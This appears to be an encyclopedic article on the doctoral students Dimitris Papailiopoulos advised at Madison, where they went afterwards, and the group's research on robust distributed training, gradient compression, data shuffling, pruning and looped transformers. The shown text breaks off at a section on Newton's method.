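# Dimitris Papailiopoulos as doctoral advisor and the students of his Madison group

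## Who Papailiopoulos advised and where they went

Dimitris Papailiopoulos is a machine learning researcher who is an associate professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and a principal researcher in Microsoft Research's AI Frontiers lab. He earned a five-year diploma (2007) and a master's degree (2009) at the Technical University of Crete, spent three and a half years as a graduate student at the University of Southern California, and finished his doctorate under Alex Dimakis at the University of Texas at Austin in 2014. He then spent two years as a postdoc at Berkeley with Ben Recht and Kannan Ramchandran, and joined the Madison faculty in August 2016. In 2018 he co-founded MLSys, a conference for research at the intersection of machine learning and computer systems. Most of this history is in his University of Wisconsin–Madison faculty profile, *Dimitris Papailiopoulos*; Microsoft's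 *Dimitris Papailiopoulos* lists his position there.

The faculty profile also lists a leave from fall 2025 to spring 2026, and in February 2026 Papailiopoulos's homepage described him as on leave at Microsoft Research. It is unclear whether he has returned to Madison. In August 2026 the university profile still carried the leave notice, although its dates had passed, and listed no courses for the fall. He may have extended his leave, or the profile may simply not have been updated. He seems to have kept supervising students, since the profile lists dissertation-research courses under his name for every term of the leave and for the summer after it. The courses are in two departments because he holds a chair in electrical and computer engineering and a courtesy appointment in computer sciences.

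Papailiopoulos started his Madison group when he joined the faculty. In a 2016 interview with WNCG, his old research centre at Austin, published as *Alum Dimitris Papailiopoulos Joins UW-Madison Faculty*, he said he was looking for graduate students to work on problems that combine machine learning, computer systems and coding theory, the mathematics of adding redundancy to data so that it survives errors. He credited Dimakis with giving him that unusual mix of tools, and hoped to be "a small fraction as good" an advisor to his own students. He thought new doctoral students would need a taste for good problems and an ability to communicate, as well as skill in mathematics or programming. He also advised them not to wait until their fourth year to find out that they had the wrong advisor.

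Four terms come up in nearly all of his students' later work. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. If a model predicts an output by multiplying the input by a weight *w*, then *w* is its only parameter. A gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the model's error on some data fastest, along with how steep that rise is. Training mostly consists of repeatedly computing a gradient and moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. A token is a unit of text that a language model reads or writes, such as a digit or part of a word. A transformer is the neural network design behind current language models, which processes a sequence of tokens through stacked layers.

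### Telling an advisor from a co-author

The clearest evidence that a professor advised a doctorate is the student's own statement on a CV or homepage. The next best source is the dissertation, especially its acknowledgements. The co-advisors are the third source, since several of these students had two advisors and one had three.

Liu Yang is the student with three advisors. The title page of her computer sciences dissertation, *Internal Representations, Computation, and Efficiency in Transformers* (2026), lists the six professors who approved it after an oral examination on 18 February 2026: Robert Nowak, Papailiopoulos, Kangwook Lee, Frederic Sala, Jiawei Zhang and Ramya Vinayak. The title page does not show which of them supervised the work, but in the acknowledgements Yang thanks "not just one, but three outstanding advisors", meaning Nowak, Papailiopoulos and Lee. She names Sala, Zhang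 and Vinayak in a separate paragraph for members of her examining committees.

Yang is also unusually specific about what each advisor contributed. Nowak gave her freedom over her time and her choice of research, and was available when she was stuck. She took from Lee a high standard of work and, after a meeting that had gone poorly, advice about taking ownership of her research. Papailiopoulos drew her towards language models and in-context learning (doing a new task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's parameters), a move she counts among the most important decisions of her doctorate. She credits him with an instinct for problems that matter, and says she learned from him how to present research. He had singled out both skills in the 2016 interview. The details differ so much from one advisor to the next that they probably describe three distinct ways of supervising,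 even though people rarely criticize their advisors in acknowledgements.

Co-authorship is weaker evidence of advising than a committee seat. In 2020 eight people published *Attack of the Tails*, on planting hidden misbehaviour in models that many devices train together, including Papailiopoulos and five students then at Madison: Hongyi Wang, Kartik Sreenivasan, Shashank Rajput, Harit Vishwakarma and Saurabh Agarwal. He advised four of the five students, but the author list doesn't show that Vishwakarma is the exception. Vishwakarma's co-advisors were Sala and Vinayak, according to Robey (2025) in *Celebrating Computer Sciences’ PhD students*, a department article that gives the advisors of 33 people who defended between June 2024 and May 2025.

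According to the same article, Kangwook Lee was the only advisor of two students who could easily be mistaken for Papailiopoulos's. Ziqian Lin wrote with Papailiopoulos on adapting language models to other kinds of data. Ying Fan's dissertation deals partly with looped transformers, which feed their output back in as input so that the same layers run many times. Looped transformers are one of the Papailiopoulos group's best-known subjects.

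Yang thanks her labmates by professor and lists twelve people under "Dimitris' lab", including Wang, Rajput, Sreenivasan, Agarwal, Nayoung Lee, Angeliki Giannou and Zheyang Xiong. The list shows that they belonged to the lab, but it takes a second source to show that any of them was a doctoral student there, because Yang gives no ranks and labs include people at all stages. Her list for Kangwook Lee's lab, for example, includes Jy-yong Sohn, who was a postdoctoral researcher, and Michael Gira, who was an undergraduate. She also names each person under only one professor, even Nayoung Lee, whom Papailiopoulos and Kangwook Lee advise together. Yang came to Madison in 2020, so her list probably omits students who had left by then.

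### The advisees and their posts

The table covers the six lab members above whose doctoral status is on record, plus Yang and Xiong, whose status is not. A date in brackets is when a source reported the post, unless the cell says otherwise.

| Name | Department | Advisors | Doctorate | Dissertation | First job afterwards | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hongyi Wang | Computer Sciences | Papailiopoulos | 2016–2021 | Title unknown | Postdoctoral fellow, Carnegie Mellon (from September 2021) | Assistant professor, Rutgers (from September 2025) |
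| Shashank Rajput | Computer Sciences | Papailiopoulos | Completed; dates unknown | Title unknown | Unknown; MosaicML (Databricks) is the earliest on record | Research scientist, MosaicML (Databricks) (December 2025) |
| Kartik Sreenivasan | Computer Sciences | Papailiopoulos | Began August 2018; end unknown | Title unknown | Databricks, as planned before graduation (undated) | Probably IFM (August 2026); Apple in a weaker source (June 2026) |
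| Saurabh Agarwal | Computer Sciences | Shivaram Venkataraman, Papailiopoulos | Defended between June 2024 and May 2025 | *Reducing synchronization overheads in Machine Learning systems* | Postdoctoral researcher, UT Austin (June 2025) | The same |
| Liu Yang | Computer Sciences | Robert Nowak, Papailiopoulos, Kangwook Lee | 2020 to February 2026 | *Internal Representations, Computation, and Efficiency in Transformers* | Unknown | Unknown |
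| Angeliki Giannou | Unknown | Papailiopoulos; any co-advisor unknown | Defence in May 2026, on second-hand evidence | Title unknown | Unknown | Doctoral student (May 2026) |
| Nayoung Lee | Electrical and Computer Engineering | Papailiopoulos, Kangwook Lee | Apparently unfinished in July 2026 | None yet | None yet | Doctoral student (July 2026) |
| Zheyang Xiong | Unknown | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

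Five of the six people with a known department took or are taking their degree in computer sciences. The sixth, Nayoung Lee, is from electrical and computer engineering, where Papailiopoulos has his main appointment.

In the table, Wang, Rajput and Sreenivasan each name only Papailiopoulos as their advisor, though a CV or homepage may leave out a second advisor who played a smaller part. Agarwal, Yang and Nayoung Lee had or have other advisors as well, including Kangwook Lee in two of the three cases. Papailiopoulos and Kangwook Lee had worked together before Papailiopoulos, and later Lee, took jobs in Madison. Lee was a doctoral student at Berkeley while Papailiopoulos was a postdoctoral researcher there, and they wrote a paper on the straggler problem, in which one slow machine holds up all the others in a shared computation. A University of Wisconsin–Madison profile of Lee, from when he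 was new to the faculty, describes their solution as borrowed from information and coding theory.

**Hongyi Wang** began the doctorate in 2016, the year Papailiopoulos arrived, and worked mainly on training one model across many machines. Wang's CV lists 35 publications, twelve of them with Papailiopoulos. Three of the twelve came out after Wang had left, the last in 2023. Eric Xing hosted Wang at Carnegie Mellon University, first as a postdoctoral fellow from September 2021 and then as a senior research scientist from February 2023 to July 2024. Xing also co-authored two of the three later papers with Papailiopoulos. In August 2024 Wang became head of infrastructure at GenBio AI, a company that builds AI models for biology, and led work there on the platforms for running and fine-tuning models.

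Wang has been an assistant professor of computer science at Rutgers University since September 2025. The CV gives no end date for the GenBio post, so the two jobs may have overlapped. Wang runs RAISL there, a research group working on systems for efficient and trustworthy machine learning. It has six student researchers, listed in the CV as four doctoral students and two undergraduates. Wang is the only person in the table known to be supervising doctoral students.

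**Shashank Rajput** came to Madison from the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur and was publishing with the group by 2019, when he and Wang shared first authorship of a paper on training that tolerates faulty machines. He later moved towards the theory of transformers. In December 2025, his homepage listed Papailiopoulos as his advisor and his job as research scientist on the language-model pretraining team at MosaicML, part of the data company Databricks. It gave no dates for the degree or the job, so whether anything came between them is unknown. He and Wang kept working together after Madison and co-wrote a 2024 paper on compressing models, without Papailiopoulos.

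**Kartik Sreenivasan** worked at the software company Adobe in Bangalore for three years before starting the doctorate in August 2018. In a CV from the middle of the doctorate, Sreenivasan names Papailiopoulos as advisor and lists four terms of teaching assistantships, from cryptography to numerical linear algebra. Sreenivasan's research ranged from attacks on shared training to teaching small transformers arithmetic. The defence date is missing, but Robey does not list Sreenivasan among the people who defended between June 2024 and May 2025, so the defence was either before or after that period.

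Sources disagree about where Sreenivasan works now. In June 2026, LLMpeople's *National Institute of Technology Karnataka*, part of a third-party directory of AI researchers, listed Apple as Sreenivasan's employer. It also summarised an older version of Sreenivasan's homepage, from the final year of the doctorate, that mentioned an upcoming job as a research scientist at Databricks. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *Kartik Sreenivasan*, a user profile on a site where developers share AI models, listed IFM. This most likely stands for the Institute of Foundation Models, a laboratory of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, though the profile does not spell it out.

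IFM looks like the better answer because users manage their own Hugging Face profiles, and this one is two months newer than the directory entry, which someone else compiled. The profile isn't conclusive, since it still lists Databricks and Madison among Sreenivasan's organizations and so can include old affiliations. A move from Databricks to Apple and then to IFM would fit the evidence, but neither source gives a start date for any of the three.

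**Saurabh Agarwal** has the clearest record after Yang's. Robey names Shivaram Venkataraman and Papailiopoulos as co-advisors, gives the dissertation title, and lists Agarwal as a postdoctoral researcher at UT Austin, where Papailiopoulos earned his own doctorate. The dissertation is about the time machines lose waiting for each other during training.

**Liu Yang** did three internships during her six years in Madison, two at Meta and one at Google. The first was on Meta's advertising models, and the last was with a Google team led by Nikunj Saunshi and Sashank Reddi. She writes warmly about the Google internship and may have gone there, but where she went after February 2026 is unknown. Hers is the only one of these dissertations whose text has turned up. Only a title has turned up for Agarwal's, and neither title nor text for those of Wang, Rajput, Sreenivasan and Giannou.

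**Nayoung Lee** studies how language models generalize beyond their training data, with arithmetic as a main test case. She interned at Amazon Web Services in the summer of 2025. She was still a doctoral candidate in May 2026, and in July the University of Wisconsin–Madison's electrical and computer engineering department still listed her in its directory of doctoral students. Directories are often updated late, so she may have defended that summer, but there is no sign that she did.

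**Angeliki Giannou** was a doctoral student, and Yang places Giannou in Papailiopoulos's lab. Together, those two facts make him the advisor, or at least one of them. Giannou's homepage, which still read "PhD student" in May 2026, names neither an advisor nor a department. Papailiopoulos co-authored four of the six papers listed there, including the one that showed how a looped transformer can work as a programmable computer, but the Vishwakarma case shows that co-authorship alone proves little. Giannou's defence is less certain, because the only evidence for it is a relayed post from May 2026, which does not name a new employer.

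**Zheyang Xiong** is the only person in the table who may not belong there, because no source gives Xiong's degree programme, department or advisor. Xiong appears in Yang's list of the lab and is first author of a 2025 paper, with Papailiopoulos among many co-authors, on language models that carry out several in-context tasks at once. A doctoral advisee would typically lead a paper from inside the lab, but a master's student or a visitor might also do so.

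## Making training across many machines reliable and cheap

The group's first large task, from about 2017 to 2022, was distributed training, in which many machines train one model by each computing gradients and sharing them. In the simplest setup, one machine is the server, which holds the current model, and the others are workers. In each round, the server sends the model to the workers. Each worker computes a gradient on its share of a batch of training examples and sends it back. The server then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small step against the average.

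### When a worker sends the wrong gradient

A Byzantine worker is one that may send back anything, because its hardware is faulty or an attacker controls it. One such worker can ruin the average of all the workers' gradients. If 44 of 45 workers send roughly the correct gradient *g* and the last sends −100*g*, the average is (44 − 100)/45 times *g*, or about −1.24*g*, so the server takes a slightly larger step than it should, in the opposite direction.

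A common defence was to replace the average with the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the submitted gradients is smallest, because a single outlier cannot move it far. But in *DRACO* (2018), Lingjiao Chen, Hongyi Wang, Zachary Charles and Papailiopoulos pointed out that finding this point can take longer than computing the gradients, and that the proofs that it works assume an error surface with a single valley, which neural networks don't have. They used coding theory instead.

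In DRACO, several workers compute each gradient and the server takes a vote. If at most *s* workers are Byzantine, 2*s* + 1 copies are enough, since at least *s* + 1 of them come from honest workers and agree.

With nine workers, ordinary training splits the batch into nine parts and gives each worker one. Under DRACO with *s* = 1, the server divides the workers into three groups of three, and all the members of a group receive the same three parts. Each worker computes three gradients and sends their sum. If one worker sends a wrong sum, the other two in its group still match, and the server keeps their sum. It then adds the sums it kept from the three groups and divides by nine, which gives exactly the average that nine honest workers would have produced. Each worker computes three gradients instead of one, for a total of 27 instead of nine, but still sends only one gradient-sized message.

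Chen and colleagues proved that any scheme that recovers the exact answer despite *s* Byzantine workers needs at least 2*s* + 1 copies. With only 2*s* copies, the *s* Byzantine workers could all send the same false answer while the *s* honest ones sent the true one, and the server could not tell which was correct.

They tested DRACO on ResNet-152, a large image-recognition network, with 45 workers, five of them Byzantine. In one test, a round took about 254 seconds with the geometric median and 68 with DRACO's vote, compared with 30 with no protection. Most of the difference between the two methods was at the server, where the median took 212 seconds and the vote less than 8. DRACO's redundancy raised the workers' computing time from under 2 seconds to nearly 21. On smaller problems, DRACO reached a given accuracy roughly 2 to 19 times faster than the median, which in some runs never reached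 it.

DRACO's weakness is that it needs more copies of each computation for every additional Byzantine worker, and guarding against five takes 11. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) gives up exact recovery so that it can use far fewer copies. The server assigns the workers at random to small groups, and each group votes as in DRACO. A few groups may have a Byzantine majority and produce a wrong result, so the server averages the winning votes in batches and applies a robust rule, such as a median, to those averages.

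In the experiments, 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, formed 15 groups of three. A group is lost only if at least two of its members are Byzantine, and with random grouping the expected number of lost groups is about 0.43. The vote therefore reduces the share of bad inputs from 11% to about 3%, with three times the computation instead of eleven times. The server also saves time because it runs the computationally heavy robust rule on a handful of averages instead of every worker's gradient.

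Rajput and colleagues tested DETOX against an attack in which the Byzantine workers collude and send gradients just far enough from the average to do damage without being noticed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, taking the median of each gradient entry separately gave 43.7% accuracy on its own and 86.21% with DETOX. The older rules already worked against a cruder attack that reverses the gradient, but DETOX made training faster, for instance cutting the time to reach 90% accuracy by a factor of five.

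The theory behind DETOX shows that group size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of Byzantine workers to keep the number of bad votes roughly constant, with high probability. The proof assumes that at most one worker in 80 is Byzantine, but in the experiments one in nine was. DETOX also requires the server to own the data and hand it out, which rules out federated learning, where data stay on users' devices. The group studied that setting in its 2020 paper on backdoors.

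In current work on language models, the same problem appears as silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. *TrainSDC* (2026) lists duplicated execution and checks on selected computations among the existing defences. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that uses redundancy already present in the training run. All copies of the model should stay identical, so the team periodically compared short fingerprints of the weights, and a mismatch pointed to a defective chip. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes detecting a harmful update and recomputing the latest step.

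Catching an error and rerunning a step takes much less computation than doing everything 2*s* + 1 times in every round. Redundancy is therefore still in use, though DRACO's constant voting doesn't appear in any of these three accounts. In 2018, Chen and colleagues traced the principle of redundancy to John von Neumann's 1956 work on unreliable circuits.

### Sending less data

A gradient has one number for every parameter, so each worker sends as much data per round as the model contains. Lin, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Gradient Compression*, found 99.9% of the exchanged gradient data redundant and compressed it by a factor of 270 to 600 without losing accuracy. A year later, the Madison group's *ATOMO* (Wang, Sievert and colleagues, 2018) split each gradient into simple components and sent a random few, chosen so that the result matched the full gradient on average.

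Compressing gradients also takes time, and it has to happen in every round. *Pufferfish* (Wang, Agarwal and Papailiopoulos, 2021) avoids this step by shrinking the model itself, which also shrinks the gradient. It uses low-rank factorization, which replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs is a matrix of 1,000,000 parameters. Factoring replaces it with the product of a 1,000 by 100 matrix and a 100 by 1,000 matrix, which together have 200,000 parameters. The shared dimension, 100, is the rank. Both the gradient and the work of multiplying by the layer become five times smaller. An *m* by *n* layer factored at rank *r* has *r*(*m* + *n*) parameters, so factoring this layer reduces the number of parameters at any rank below 500. The factored layer is less flexible because its output depends on only 100 numbers computed from the input.

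That loss matters if training starts from the thin matrices. Trained that way, ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network, lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection. Wang and colleagues recovered most of that accuracy with two changes. They left the early layers unfactored, because errors there build up through the rest of the network. They also trained the full-size model for roughly the first tenth of the run before factoring it with the singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the best low-rank approximation to a matrix. For ResNet-50, this one-time factoring took a little over two seconds.

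The resulting ResNet-50 had 15.2 million parameters instead of 25.6 million and reached 75.62% accuracy, compared with 75.99% for the full-size model. On eight machines it finished training 1.64 times faster. The phrase "at no extra cost" in the paper's subtitle is slightly overstated, because the method loses a little accuracy and adds two settings to tune. Reduced communication explains only part of the speedup, since a factored ResNet-18 trained 1.48 times faster than the original on a single chip, with no network involved.

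A factored transformer for translation did suspiciously well, scoring 26.87 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the full-size one scored 19.05. The full-size model was probably undertrained, since it also fitted the training data worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that factoring may act as regularization, which stops a model from memorizing its training data, but that would not explain the worse fit.

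The group then tested whether compressing gradients was worth the trouble at all. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems*, compared three popular methods with well-optimized ordinary training on up to 96 chips, at the network speeds typical of a data centre. Out of more than 200 setups, compression was faster in six. They gave three reasons:

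- **Ordinary training hides much of its communication.** A machine can send the gradient of one layer while it is still computing the next. For ResNet-50 this cut the time by up to 46%. Compression can't take place in the background so easily, because it competes with the gradient computation for the same chip.
- **Compressing is slow.** For BERT, a language model and the largest of the three models tested, ordinary training on 96 chips was only about 200 milliseconds per round slower than perfect scaling. Any method has to compress, send and decompress within that time to gain anything. On the much smaller ResNet-50, the compression steps alone took between 16 and 130 milliseconds.
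- **Many compressed gradients cannot be summed along the way.** Modern systems pass partial sums around a ring of machines, which keeps each machine's traffic nearly constant however many there are. Methods that send only the signs or only the largest entries don't fit this pattern, so every machine has to collect every other machine's message.

The last problem could be severe. With ResNet-101 on 96 chips, a round took 262 milliseconds without compression and 1,042 milliseconds with a method that sent one thirty-second of the data. The study lists ATOMO among the methods with this flaw, so its results count against the group's own earlier work. They probably count against DRACO and DETOX too, because a vote or a median requires each worker's gradient separately, and machines that pass partial sums around a ring receive only combined gradients.

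Agarwal and colleagues cited Pufferfish as a way to avoid the compression step but did not test it. They measured only time per round and ignored any loss of accuracy, which favored the methods they did test. *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios* (2024) sets a stricter standard, that a method should reach a target accuracy sooner than ordinary training that sends 16-bit numbers.

Compression did help on slow networks. In simulations by Agarwal and colleagues of training ResNet-101 on 64 chips, it stopped helping above about 8 gigabits per second, just below the speeds data centres offered. Recent research has also turned to slow networks. In DiLoCo, a method described in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), each worker trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the accumulated change. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model with 107 billion parameters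 over a network of 1 gigabit per second.

Researchers now combine older ways of saving communication with sharing updates less often, an idea that did not come from the Madison group. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) adds a step that sends only the largest entries of each update, and *LoRDO* (2026) combines infrequent communication with low-rank optimization.

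### Why shuffling the data helps

Training also becomes cheaper if it needs fewer steps. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model using one or a few examples at a time. Programmers normally shuffle the data, go through all of it once, and shuffle again for the next pass. For a long time, most of the theory covered a different version, in which each step draws an example at random from the full set. With that version, a pass over a large data set misses about 37% of the examples and uses some others more than once.

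Theorists preferred random draws because each one gives the correct gradient on average, regardless of earlier draws. After a shuffle, the remaining examples depend on those already used. In *Closing the convergence gap of SGD without replacement*, Rajput, Gupta and Papailiopoulos (2020) determined how fast SGD with shuffling converges for two classes of problem. In the table, *n* is the number of examples and *T* is the total number of steps. The error is the expected squared distance from the best parameters, and the last column omits constants and logarithmic factors.

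| Order of examples | Shape of the total error | Error after *T* steps | With *n* = 1,000 and *T* = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Strongly convex | 1/*T* | 10⁻⁷ |
| Shuffled | Strongly convex, a sum of smooth functions | *n*/*T*² | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Shuffled | Strongly convex and quadratic | 1/*T*² + *n*²/*T*³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Establishing each of the two shuffled rates required a proof that the method converges at least that fast and a proof that it cannot always converge faster. Other researchers had already supplied one proof for each rate. Rajput, Anant Gupta and Papailiopoulos supplied the first kind for quadratics and the second kind for sums of smooth functions.

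Shuffling helps because every example updates the model exactly once per pass. Near the best parameters, the model hardly moves during a pass, so the random parts of those updates nearly cancel, and *n* small steps come close to *n* steps using the true gradient of all the data. To show the limit of this benefit, Rajput and colleagues built an error function that is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other. Partway through a pass, the model moves to one side or the other, and because the slopes differ, the updates no longer cancel.

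The assumptions are strong. Each example's error must be convex, meaning bowl-shaped. The total must curve upwards everywhere by at least *μ*, gradients must be bounded and change no faster than a rate *L*, and the model must stay within a bounded region. The quadratic result also needs at least 128(*L*/*μ*)² log *T* passes over the data. With 1,000 examples, that is about 1,850 passes even in the easiest case, where *L* equals *μ*, although the paper says this dependence on *L*/*μ* is probably not the best possible. The results suggest why shuffling works in practice, but they don't prove it for neural networks, which are not convex.

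Rajput, Kangwook Lee and Papailiopoulos found in *Permutation-Based SGD* (2021) that whether a random order is best depends on the problem. For some functions of a single variable, certain orders converge exponentially faster than random ones, though the proof does not give a practical way to find them. In higher dimensions that advantage can disappear. For quadratics they found a simple improvement, FlipFlop, which runs every second pass in reverse. Later steps in a pass reduce the effect of earlier ones, and reversing the order evens this out. If the programmer shuffles only once, at the start, FlipFlop improves the error after *K* passes from 1/(*nK*²) to 1/(*n*²*K*²) + 1/(*nK*⁴), again ignoring constants and logarithms.

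### Finding a small network before training

Pufferfish made networks smaller by thinning whole layers. Deleting individual weights also works, and often removes most of a trained network with little loss of accuracy. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018, holds that a good small network already exists among the random starting weights, and that training it alone would be enough. This small network is hard to find, and the best-known method is to train the full network, delete the smallest weights, reset the rest and repeat. On harder tasks, this worked only after some initial training, so it no longer found the small network among the random starting weights.

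Faster methods had a different flaw. They identified how many connections each layer needed, but not which ones. When other researchers randomly shuffled the selected connections within each layer, accuracy barely changed.

*Rare Gems* (2022), by Sreenivasan, Sohn, Liu Yang, Wang, Kangwook Lee, Papailiopoulos and others, proposed a method called Gem-Miner. It freezes a network's random weights and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. The network uses only the weights that score above 0.5, and training adjusts the scores instead of the weights. A penalty pushes scores down, and at regular intervals the algorithm permanently removes the lowest-scoring weights until the network reaches its target size. The surviving weights are then trained in the ordinary way.

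Before that last stage, one image network with 1.4% of its weights left scored above 90% on CIFAR-10 while every remaining weight still had its random starting value. At the same sparsity, a ResNet-20 reached 77.89% after training, compared with 74.52% for the older method. Finding the small network took 150 passes over the data instead of 2,850. Gem-Miner also passed the shuffling test. Shuffling the connections in a ResNet-20 with 3.72% of its weights left cut accuracy from 83.4% to 78.73%, so the choice of weights mattered.

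Sreenivasan and colleagues report that Gem-Miner was sensitive to its settings, occasionally deleted an entire layer, and sometimes did worse than the older method when 20% or 50% of the weights remained. Deleting weights after full training was also more accurate on ResNet-20, at 80.21%, though it took ten times as many passes. Gem-Miner saves computation only in comparison with repeated pruning. It trains a score for every weight in the full network for as many passes as training that network would take, then trains the small network for the same number of passes.

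## Using transformers to run and learn algorithms

Papailiopoulos's group moved from distributed training to transformers in 2022 and 2023. The first step on record is *LIFT* (2022), a paper about whether language models can learn from data that isn't language. Dinh, Zeng and colleagues turned each row of a data table into a sentence, such as the measurements of an iris followed by its species. They then fine-tuned two existing language models, GPT-3 and the smaller GPT-J, by training them a little further on these sentences. The models kept their usual design and wrote their answers as text.

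On data where one class forms a ring around the other, GPT-3 classified 81.17% of points correctly, while logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, did no better than chance. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, GPT-3 reached 98.15%. It did worse with many classes, scoring 59.37% on one data set with 100 classes, compared with 81.98% for a support vector machine, an older standard method. Predicting numbers was also harder, because the training loss compares tokens and does not measure how close a wrong number is to the right one.

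*LIFT* came mainly from Kangwook Lee's lab. Going by the lab lists in Yang's dissertation, six of its nine authors belonged to that lab, and Rajput was the only student from Papailiopoulos's. Papailiopoulos's group was still publishing on pruning in the same year. Its work on transformers began with the looped transformer paper of January 2023, whose joint first authors were Angeliki Giannou and Rajput.

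Three students moved to this subject from older ones. Rajput had worked on faulty workers and data shuffling, and Sreenivasan and Yang had worked on pruning. In 2023 Sreenivasan co-wrote the group's first arithmetic paper and a study of chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Giannou, Nayoung Lee and Zheyang Xiong began their work with Papailiopoulos on the new subject. Giannou also lists two 2021 papers, written with other people, on how players learn in repeated games. Agarwal wrote a dissertation on distributed training, one of the older subjects.

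Yang followed Papailiopoulos into language models, but she doesn't explain in her acknowledgements why he made the move. He may have found his old subject less attractive after the group found in 2021 that gradient compression is rarely worthwhile, and the rapid improvement in language models may have drawn him, but both explanations are guesses.

### A transformer that runs programs

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps each time it processes an input. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) removed this limit by feeding the output back in as the next input. They worked out weights that make the looped transformer behave like a simple computer.

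The input is a grid of numbers with three parts: a memory, a list of instructions and a workspace. The workspace includes a program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. Each pass through the transformer executes one instruction.

The computer has only one kind of instruction, which names two memory cells and another instruction. The computer subtracts the first cell from the second and stores the result in the second. If the result is zero or less, it jumps to the named instruction. Otherwise, it continues with the next one. Any computer program can be translated into a list of such instructions, given enough memory.

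Suppose cell A holds 3, cell B holds 5 and cell Z holds 0. Instruction 1 is "A, B, 3", instruction 2 is "Z, Z, 1" and instruction 3 ends the program.

| Pass | Instruction | Subtraction | Zero or less? | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B = 5 − 3 = 2 | No | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Z = 0 − 0 = 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | B = 2 − 3 = −1 | Yes | 3 |

Instruction 2 always gives zero, so its only effect is to send the program back to instruction 1. The two instructions keep subtracting 3 from B until B is zero or negative.

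The first pass goes through these steps:

1. **Fetch the instruction.** This uses attention, the part of a transformer layer that copies information between positions. Every column of the grid has an address made of +1s and −1s. With eight columns an address has three entries. Multiplying two addresses entry by entry and adding up gives 3 if they are the same and at most 1 if they differ. The layer magnifies this gap until practically only the column that matches the program counter counts, and copies that column into the workspace.
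2. **Fetch the numbers.** Attention finds cells A and B in the same way.
3. **Subtract.** In four-bit binary, 3 is 0011. Flipping the bits and adding 1 gives 1101, which stands for −3. Adding 5, or 0101, gives 0010 once the carry drops off the end, and that is 2.
4. **Store the result and move the counter.** The transformer writes 2 into cell B. Because 2 is positive, it raises the program counter by one.
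5. **Clean up.** Attention copies are slightly inexact, so a last layer rounds every entry to the nearest allowed value.

All this takes nine layers. A longer program needs more passes and slightly taller columns, but no more layers.

Giannou and colleagues then replaced subtraction with a choice of functions, such as matrix multiplication. With 13 layers in a loop, the transformer can invert a matrix, find its dominant eigenvector or train a small neural network on data in its input. They proved that suitable weights exist and that 13 layers are enough however many steps the algorithm takes, but they set all the weights by hand and didn't show that training would find them. They suggest that models like GPT-3 might use similar internal routines, but warn that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". They left implementing the constructions and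 measuring their errors to later work.

The ability to run programs comes more from the loop than from attention. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves that a looped 23-layer network without attention can also act as a programmable computer. Giannou and colleagues had already noted that networks without attention could do this, though they expected some functions to need many more layers.

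### Training a loop to solve regression problems

The next question was whether a looped transformer could learn an algorithm from data. Yang, Lee and colleagues tested this with linear regression in *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023). In each prompt, a hidden set of weights turns 20 input numbers into one output. The model sees up to 40 examples and then predicts the output for a new input. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

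There are two textbook ways to find the weights. Least squares does it in one calculation but involves inverting a matrix, which is hard for a transformer to learn. Gradient descent needs only multiplication and repeats the same step many times, which suits a loop.

Yang and colleagues compared a standard 12-layer transformer with a single layer that ran 20 times. One training choice that mattered was to add the original prompt back in at every loop. The next output is then *M*(*Y*ₜ + *P*), where *M* is the layer, *Y*ₜ is the output after *t* loops, and *P* is the prompt. Without the added prompt, the error grew quickly once the model ran for more loops than in training.

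The second was to average the loss over roughly the last 15 of the 20 loops. This encourages the model to reach a good answer and stay there, whereas a loss computed only at loop 20 would not penalise errors in the loops just before it. Averaging over more loops takes more memory and can make training unstable, while averaging over fewer gave worse results.

The looped model matched the standard one and came close to least squares with 0.79 million parameters, about 8% of the standard model's 9.48 million. It doesn't save computation, though. A single layer needed about 20 loops to do as well as an eight-layer standard transformer, and with 12 loops it did worse than the 12-layer model.

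The looped model did particularly well when only three of the 20 hidden weights were non-zero. It beat the standard transformer on these problems, and with fewer than ten examples it also beat the Lasso, a standard method for solving them. With 40 examples, the Lasso was more accurate. Yang and colleagues think the loop favours simple solutions. The looped model also matched the standard transformer on decision trees and small neural networks, although the decision trees took 70 loops in training.

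The title overstates what the model can do. When Yang and colleagues made the inputs three times larger than in training, the looped model did worse than the standard one, whereas least squares works at any scale. They conclude that the looped model imitates an algorithm only on data like its training data.

A later proof suggests why. According to a review in *Context Collapse* (2026), Gatmiry and colleagues showed in 2024 that a looped transformer trained on linear regression ends up doing gradient descent, with step sizes tuned to the spread of the training inputs. If Yang's model does something similar, inputs three times larger would make its steps nine times too big, because the gradient grows with the square of the inputs. Repeating those steps would then move the model's estimate away from the answer.

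### Newton's method in fewer layers

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the error. Newton's method also uses the error's curvature and needs far fewer steps near the best answer, but each step requires inverting a matrix.

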